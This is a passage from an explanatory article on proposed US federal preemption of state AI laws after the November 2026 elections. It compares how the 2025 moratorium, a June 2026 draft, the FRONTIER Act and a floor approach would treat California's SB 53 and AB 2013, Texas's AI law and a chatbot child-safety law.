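Axios predicted in June that if Democrats won the House, their own framework would probably replace Trahan's bipartisan deal. Democrats won both chambers in November. On November 19, Trahan published a new summary of her plan that called for "floor preemption", under which the federal bill would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. Broadband Breakfast described the FRONTIER Act as the leading bill and said it was being rewritten to protect stronger state rules.

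The advocates who had held out in June could count this as a success, since they were now being offered federal rules that states could exceed. But the person offering them could not deliver them alone, because a bill in 2027 will still need 60 votes in the Senate and President Trump's signature. Letting states exceed the federal rules also gives companies and Republicans little of the uniformity they wanted in return for accepting those rules. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, and he has much less reason to keep negotiating over a bill that lets California and New York keep adding requirements.

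Republicans control both chambers until January, so a year-end bill is their last chance to pass a ceiling while they set the agenda. The NDAA is the obvious candidate, as it was in 2025, but Democrats who expect to write the AI bill in January have even less reason to provide the Senate votes a ceiling needs. As of November 29, no federal statute had overridden the state AI laws.

### Four clauses applied to four state laws

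Applying each proposal to the same state laws shows most clearly how they differ in practice. The proposals compared here are the ten-year moratorium that the House passed in May 2025, the June 2026 draft, the FRONTIER Act as introduced, and a floor limited to the FRONTIER Act's three subjects. Trahan's floor could differ from this last one, depending on its final wording.

The first two examples of state laws are SB 53 and AB 2013, which is not about catastrophic risk. Another is Texas's AI law, which among other things forbids developing a system intended to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes, or one that impersonates a child while describing sexual conduct. The last is a child safety law for chatbots, such as Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act, which applies to chatbot operators.

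| | SB 53 (California) | AB 2013 (California) | Texas's AI law | Child safety chatbot law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 House moratorium | Blocked for ten years | Blocked for ten years | Blocked for ten years, except provisions with criminal penalties | Blocked for ten years, except provisions with criminal penalties |
| June 2026 draft | Mostly blocked for three years | Blocked for three years | Limits on development almost certainly blocked for three years | Unclear |
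| FRONTIER Act | Main duties probably blocked, with no end date; whistleblower protections probably survive | Probably survives | Survives | Survives |
| Floor on the same three subjects | Stricter parts survive | Survives | Survives | Survives |

The moratorium is the simplest case, because it covered any law "regulating" AI and made no exception for children.

Under the June draft, the chatbot law is the hardest to classify. Suppose it forbids a chatbot to encourage self-harm in conversations with minors. If an operator can comply by filtering the chatbot's answers, the law regulates deployment and is not preempted. If filters don't work well enough and the operator has to retrain the model, a court could decide that the law regulates development in practice. The classification might differ between companies or change as filters improve, which is a poor basis for deciding whether a law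 is valid. SB 53 has a smaller version of the same problem because its duty to report incidents involving models already in use might count as a rule on "post-deployment activities".

The FRONTIER Act would settle the chatbot question by expressly protecting laws about minors. It probably spares AB 2013 too, because it covers disclosures about training only when they relate to catastrophic risk. A developer could argue that a summary of training data helps outsiders judge whether a model has learned dangerous biology, but that is not the purpose of AB 2013.

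Whether the clause would preempt SB 53 depends largely on the word "new" in "new substantive obligations". California could argue that obligations dating from 2025 are not new. Its opponents would point out that the clause bars states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, and that Trahan's office listed SB 53 as a target. The opponents would probably win, but Congress could avoid the lawsuit by naming the laws it means to preempt or setting a cutoff date. The whistleblower protections should survive on either reading, because they govern how a company treats its employees rather than what it discloses.

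A floor replaces these questions with a comparison between state and federal law, and the result depends on what is compared. The FRONTIER Act is stricter than SB 53 on audits and on which incidents companies must report. But a company with $600 million in yearly revenue that has spent $800 million on AI in three years has full duties under SB 53 and not under the federal bill, whose threshold for a large developer is $1 billion in spending. A court that compared the two laws as a whole might set SB 53 aside as the weaker one and free that company from those duties, while a court that compared them provision by provision would leave the company covered. Congress would also have to say whether judges or the Commerce Department make the comparison. If the department decides, a commerce secretary who dislikes state AI laws could block many of them by finding them weaker than the federal law.
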